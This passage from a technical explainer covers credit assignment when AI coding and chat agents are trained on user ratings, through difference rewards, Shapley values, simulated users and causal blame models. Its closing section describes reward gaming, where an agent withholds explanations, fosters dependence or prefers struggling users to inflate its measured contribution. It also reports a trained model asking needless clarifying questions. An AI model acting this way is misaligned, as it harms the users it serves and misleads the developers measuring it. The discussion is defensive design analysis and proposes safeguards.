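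Meta avoided this problem by using a reward model to compare answers that no user had compared. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* explains that Meta trained the reward model on a million single replies, each labelled only with whether it had received a heart. The chat model then wrote four answers to each prompt, and the training program kept the one that the reward model scored highest. If developers who name the wrong file react badly whatever the agent does, all four scores fall together and their order stays the same. However, the reward model may have learned the wrong order, for example because users leave the agent's good questions unrated.

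With one rated answer per request, a developer can instead subtract an estimated typical rating, as in the method of Richemond and colleagues described earlier. Training adjusts the model and the estimate together until, as nearly as possible,

$$r(x,y) - V(x) = \tau \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here *r* is the rating, *V*(*x*) is the typical rating for request *x*, *π* and *π*_ref are the probabilities that the model and a frozen reference copy give to the answer, and *τ* controls how far a rating can move the model from that copy.

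Suppose 70% of all ratings are thumbs-up, but only 30% of ratings on accounting requests are, because users often name the wrong file there. A thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0. If the developer subtracts the overall average of 0.7 from each rating, the accounting ratings average −0.4, and training pushes the model away from whatever it usually does on those requests. If the developer instead subtracts the accounting average of 0.3, the accounting ratings average zero.

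The estimate of *V* will never be exact, but Richemond and colleagues prove a limit on the damage this causes. The limit grows with the error in *V* and with how far the new model's behaviour differs from that of the model that produced the log. A developer who retrains often on fresh logs can therefore use a rougher estimate.

Neither version removes blame that a different answer would have avoided.

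### Replacing the model's work with a default

A difference reward measures what changes when something else takes the place of the model's work:

$$D = R(\text{user},\ \text{model}) - R(\text{user},\ \text{default})$$

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes a reward for an agent's marginal contribution to its team, meaning the difference between the team's results with and without that contribution. The result without it never happened, so someone has to run the task again or use a model to estimate the result, as the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes.

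The choice of default can reverse the verdict. In the shop, let working rounding score 1, an unchanged program 0 and a crash −1:

| Default | Outcome with the default | Reward for the faithful edit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | 0 | −1 |
| A careful agent gets the same request | −1 | 0 |

The "do nothing" default is the easiest to run, but it assigns the agent all the blame for the developer's mistake. The second default compares the agent with a careful one, which would also have edited `ledger.py`, so the agent gets no blame.

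Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, tested difference rewards on pairs of language models solving mathematics problems. A Thinker wrote out some reasoning and a Solver used it to give the final answer. For each problem, the Solver also answered without the Thinker's notes, and the Thinker's reward depended on the difference in score. The researchers compared this method, CCPO, with giving both agents the same reward. The results on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, were:

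| Base model | Shared reward | CCPO | CCPO pair without the Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | – |

The gains are 5 to 11 problems out of 500, from single training runs, and CCPO needed extra computation. Across all the test sets in this comparison, CCPO did better in 13 of 18 cases. With a different training algorithm, CCPO lowered one model's MATH500 score from 87.0% to 84.4%.

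Better teamwork may explain only part of the gain. Two of the three CCPO-trained Solvers did slightly better alone than the whole pair trained on a shared reward. CCPO also rewards the Solver partly for answers it gives alone, and the experiments don't separate the effect of this from that of the Thinker's difference reward.

Li and colleagues also prove a limit on difference rewards. If the default's score doesn't depend on what the agent did, subtracting it leaves the average training update unchanged and can only make the updates less noisy. Blame fixed by the request cancels for the same reason.

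In the shop example, suppose that asking about the file would have led to working code and a score of 0.8, after subtracting 0.2 for the developer's time. The raw scores are −1 for the edit and 0.8 for the question. Using the careful agent as the default means subtracting its score of −1 from both, which gives 0 and 1.8. The faithful edit no longer looks like a failure, but the question still leads by 1.8 points. A difference reward therefore describes each party's contribution more fairly without changing what the model learns.

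Subtracting a default score doesn't stop false credit from preserving bad work. If the user always repairs the agent's refund bug, the buggy edit and a correct one both end in working code, so they get the same score even after the subtraction. The agent's developer has to change the outcome score itself, by testing the agent's version before the user repairs it or by deducting points for the repair.

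### Averaging over good and bad partners

The Shapley value, introduced earlier as a way to split a loss, can also serve as a reward. For one user and one model, the model's share is

$$\phi = \tfrac12\big[v(U_0,M)-v(U_0,M_0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(U,M)-v(U,M_0)\big]$$

where *U* and *M* are the actual user and model, *U*₀ and *M*₀ are their defaults, and *v* is the average outcome for each pairing. The second bracket is the difference reward. The first repeats the comparison with a default user.

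Calculating the model's share requires four average outcomes when there are two parties, and each additional party doubles that number. Logs supply only one of them. *CASI* (2026), which studies agents that send several search queries at once, notes that a query's contribution depends on which other queries accompany it, and that rerunning the full set doesn't reveal that contribution. Similarly, a thousand sessions between one user and one model don't show how either would have done with a different partner.

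Published systems therefore take shortcuts. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for training a planner that hands subtasks to workers with search and coding tools. The method is named after the Shapley value, but it hides one worker's output at a time and measures the change in the final score. This is a difference reward in which the default is no output from that worker. The planner gets a share of its workers' positive credits, and every agent is also rewarded for the team's final answer and for valid tool calls.

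On four sets of research questions that required searching or several steps of reasoning, SHARP averaged 32.56% with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best competing method, MATPO, which gave all agents the same reward for the answer, averaged 30.81%. The paper's headline gain of 14.05% is relative to the average of four multi-agent systems, one of them untrained. On MuSiQue, whose questions each require several facts, accuracy was 47.0% without the individual credits, 47.6% with credit for the planner only, 48.0% with credit for the workers only and 50.8% with both. The test had 200 questions, so the gain from using both credits is about seven or eight questions. Calculating the credits roughly doubled training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch.

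Based on the credits, 13.0% of worker calls helped after training and 4.4% did harm, down from 5.5% before training. Hiding any one of the other 83% would not have changed the score.

Such credits can inherit errors in the outcome score, as one of the "harmful" calls shows. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that formal parties didn't exist yet. When that report was hidden, the planner reasoned that the governor, Thomas Jefferson, fitted the party he later led. SHARP labels a worker harmful only when hiding its work improves the score, so the anachronistic answer must have scored higher. The worker lost credit for pointing out a false assumption in the question, much as an agent might lose credit for correcting a user.

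### An example in which two methods disagree

Suppose the shop developer often names the wrong file. The developer of the agent is choosing between a version that edits at once and one that confirms the file first. The default agent is the previous version, and the default user is a more careful programmer. The average scores, out of 100, already allow for the user's time (all figures are invented):

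| | Previous agent | Edits at once | Confirms first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shop developer** | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| **Careful programmer** | 60 | 90 | 70 |

The two methods give these rewards:

| | Edits at once | Confirms first |
|---|---|---|
| **Difference reward** | 50 − 30 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| **Shapley value** | (30 + 20) / 2 = 25 | (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 |

The difference reward favours confirming first, which works better with the shop developer. The Shapley value favours editing at once, because half of it is based on a hypothetical careful programmer. Training on the Shapley value would make the agent worse for the person it works with, although the split is fairer in the sense that it holds the agent less responsible for a careless partner.

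If half of all users were careful, editing at once would be the better fixed policy, averaging 70 against 65 for always confirming first. An agent that confirmed only with careless users would average 75. A developer should therefore train on outcomes with actual users and let the agent see signs of how reliable each user is. The Shapley value is more useful for comparing agents that have worked with different users.

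### Crediting a turn for what follows

Both of those methods judge the model's whole contribution. To find out whether one question was worth asking, a developer can look ahead from that turn. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a reply *m* with the average score of the conversations that could follow it:

$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[R^*(\text{conversation so far} + m + \text{later turns})\big]$$

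*R*\* combines task success, a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write, and a language model's rating of how well the assistant engages the user. To estimate the average, GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a known goal and continues the conversation three times, for two turns each time.

In one example, the user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply writes the code immediately, wrongly assuming that the user wants lower-case text with common words removed. The other asks about such choices. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Scoring each reply on whether its solution was correct gave both zero, since one was wrong and the other contained no solution yet. Scoring each reply by where the conversation led gave the question a much higher reward, because the user's answer led to correct code. This last rule produced the right threshold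 for asking in the earlier calculation.

Wu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in this way. Its best versions solved 14.0% of coding tasks and 16.5% of mathematics problems with simulated users. The original model solved 11.0% and 12.5% when it was only prompted to ask questions. In a study of 201 people writing documents, users of the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the original and took 10.4% less time.

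After training, the model also asked almost three times as many needless questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification of 28% of the clear ones, up from 10% before training, and of 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%. The gap between the two rates widened, so the model had become better at choosing when to ask. The rating for engagement may have contributed to the needless questions, because assistants that ask questions score higher on it. One participant complained of having to repeat information.

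Looking ahead from every turn takes a lot of compute. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that sample continuations from points within a task and compare the average results before and after a step. In a session with 41 steps, sampling three continuations from every boundary would take 126 runs. The paper's own method, PROVER, has a judge pick one stretch that may have been decisive and samples only at its two ends, which would take 6 runs. This works only if the judge picks the right stretch, and judges often pick the wrong step.

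### Why a real user cannot be rerun

When all the parties are AI agents, as in CCPO and SHARP, a researcher can run them again. These experiments show that the calculation can be done and sometimes helps, but not that it works with people. A developer who has already seen the crash can't react afresh to a different edit.

Replaying the developer's recorded messages doesn't solve the problem, because each one responds to what the first agent did. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, give the example of a user who scolds an agent for saving a code change too early. If a new agent waits, the complaint makes no sense. Their system therefore extracts from a recorded session what the user wanted, what counted as success, and what prompted each request. After each of the new agent's turns, a language model checks which of these apply and writes the user's next message.

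The user simulation was tested on 89 real coding sessions. First, a judge rated how closely the simulated replies matched the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Then two agents redid each session, one told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and the other told to avoid them. A good simulation should usually favour the agent told to avoid them.

| Simulated user | Match for one reply | Match for three replies in a row | Wins for the agent that avoids the objections |
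|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-WhatIf* | 53.2 | 44.9 | 66.3% |
| *SWE-Together* | 51.3 | 40.4 | 55.6% |
| *SWE-INTERACT* | 35.0 | 31.4 | 50.6% |
| Given only the user's goals | 26.3 | 24.8 | 55.1% |

Only the first win rate is clearly better than chance. In 52% of the replays inspected for errors, the *SWE-WhatIf* user asked at least once for work the real user had never requested, and in 21% it left out a request that still applied. Errors this common could easily hide the effect of a single turn, so such replays are better suited to comparing agents over many sessions than to judging one thumbs-down.

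The simulation can also repeat false blame from the recording. Kim and colleagues assume that users accepted whatever they didn't object to, and they build the criteria for success partly from the objections. A simulated shop developer would again ask for rounding in `ledger.py` and could again complain about the accounts. The simulated users also can't edit files, so they can't reproduce repairs made by hand.

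The scoring in *SWE-WhatIf* does offer a simple way to reduce false credit. It multiplies the share of goals met, *s*, by a factor for the user's effort:

$$s \times \frac{n_{\text{real}}+1}{n_{\text{sim}}+1}$$

Here *n*_real and *n*_sim are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. If an agent meets 80% of the goals but the simulated user sends nine messages where the real user sent four, the agent's score is 0.8 × 5/10 = 0.4. The score would need a correction if used as a training reward, because a user's answer to a good question lowers it as much as a complaint does.

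The choice of simulated user also affects the results of training a model. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. People preferred the assistant trained with a language model told to play a user over the original 50.6% of the time, which was not a detectable gain. They preferred the assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages over the original 58.1% of the time.

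*CollabLLM* used a role-playing model to simulate users and still did better with real people, so such simulations can be useful. Its tasks had reference solutions to check against, which may have helped. Suh and colleagues also offer an easily checked warning sign, which is a drop in performance when an assistant is paired with a different simulator. Their assistants trained with role-players did much worse with the fine-tuned simulator, whereas the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did well with both. On a benchmark of real requests, however, training with the fine-tuned simulator instead of the basic role-player made no significant difference for coding or mathematics, so a coding agent may gain less from a realistic partner.

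Randomisation avoids simulation. A developer can't rerun the same user under different conditions, but can randomly assign similar users to the new agent, the old agent or no agent. As in the health study that assigned users to different interviewers, the difference between the groups' average outcomes estimates the new agent's average contribution, but doesn't show who caused any particular failure.

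### Causal models of responsibility

A causal model replaces some of the missing runs with assumptions. It is a set of equations, each of which gives one quantity, such as a diagnosis, in terms of its causes and some random variation. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin use such a model to compare a system in which an AI decides most cases and refers the rest with one in which a person decides them all. The blame for introducing the AI is

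$$\delta = \max\{0,\; P(\text{error}\mid\text{AI and person}) - P(\text{error}\mid\text{person alone})\}$$

and they reduce it if the AI also saves effort.

They tried this on chest X-rays. No doctor took part. A stronger neural network stood in for the doctor, and a weaker one was the AI. The combined system made 158 errors:

| Would the "doctor" alone have got it right? | Did the AI refer the case? | Errors | Who is responsible |
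|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 73 | The AI and the designer of the referral rule |
| No | No | 83 | The AI and the designer |
| No | Yes | 2 | The doctor |

Under the rule described earlier, the AI and the designer are responsible for 156 of the 158 errors, or 99%. The but-for test counts only the 73 errors, or 46%, that a referral would have prevented. In the other 83 of the 156, the "doctor" would also have been wrong.

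In the shop, their two measures give opposite results if the developer, working alone, would also have put the rounding in `ledger.py`. The error is then equally likely with and without the agent, so *δ* is zero. But the agent didn't refer the decision back, so it is responsible under their rule for individual failures.

The framework makes strong assumptions. The developer has to know which quantities influence which and what the person would have decided alone, and the influences can't form feedback loops. The framework also covers only single decisions, and Qi, Schölkopf and Jin leave sequences to future work. A coding session is a long sequence in which the user and the agent keep influencing each other, so the framework currently suits referral systems better than chat.

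In a second test, GPT-4 replaced one of two people grading essays, and the system's grades agreed with the reference grades at 0.478, where 1 is perfect agreement. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin calculated the blame as 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. This compares the system with perfect agreement, but their formal definition requires a comparison with human graders, who also disagree.

### Gaming a reward for being needed

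A model can raise its marginal contribution by improving the joint result or by making the person less able to work without it. Suppose a developer scores 60 alone and 80 with an agent, so the agent contributes 20. A year later, the developer has lost practice and the agent has filled the project with code that nobody else understands. The developer now scores 40 alone and 75 with the agent, so the agent's contribution has risen to 35 even though the joint result has got worse.

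Within one task, an agent can't gain this way if its actions don't affect the default outcome, as Li and colleagues' proof assumes. But if someone measures the default after the agent has influenced the user, the agent could gain by withholding an explanation that would have helped the user manage without it.

An agent's reward is higher when its partners are weak, even if it does nothing to weaken them. An agent that raises a beginner's score from 20 to 60 contributes 40, while one that raises an expert's score from 85 to 95 contributes 10. If a developer ranks agents by contribution without matching their users by skill, the agent with more beginners will look better. An agent that can choose its tasks would have a reason to prefer people who struggle.

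SHARP's reward contains a version of this incentive. Part of the planner's reward is the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. A planner that could answer a question alone earns nothing from this part, because hiding any worker's output doesn't change the result. It earns more if it depends on its workers, and this part doesn't penalize harmful calls. The reward for a correct final answer limits the damage, and the paper doesn't report whether planners learned to create such dependence.

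The simplest protection is to keep the joint outcome as the main reward and let judgments about individual shares adjust it only slightly. Li and colleagues tested such a scheme with two agents that scored their own and each other's contributions. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and the agents' scores could shift either figure by at most 0.2. A developer could cap the effect of a user's account of who was at fault in the same way. An angry user could then make a failure count somewhat more against the model but couldn't turn a success into a failure.

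The developer should also measure how well consenting users do without the agent on a small random share of their tasks, and plot that score next to the joint one. If the agent's contribution grows while users' own scores fall, the developer should stop rewarding the contribution and find out what the agent has been doing.
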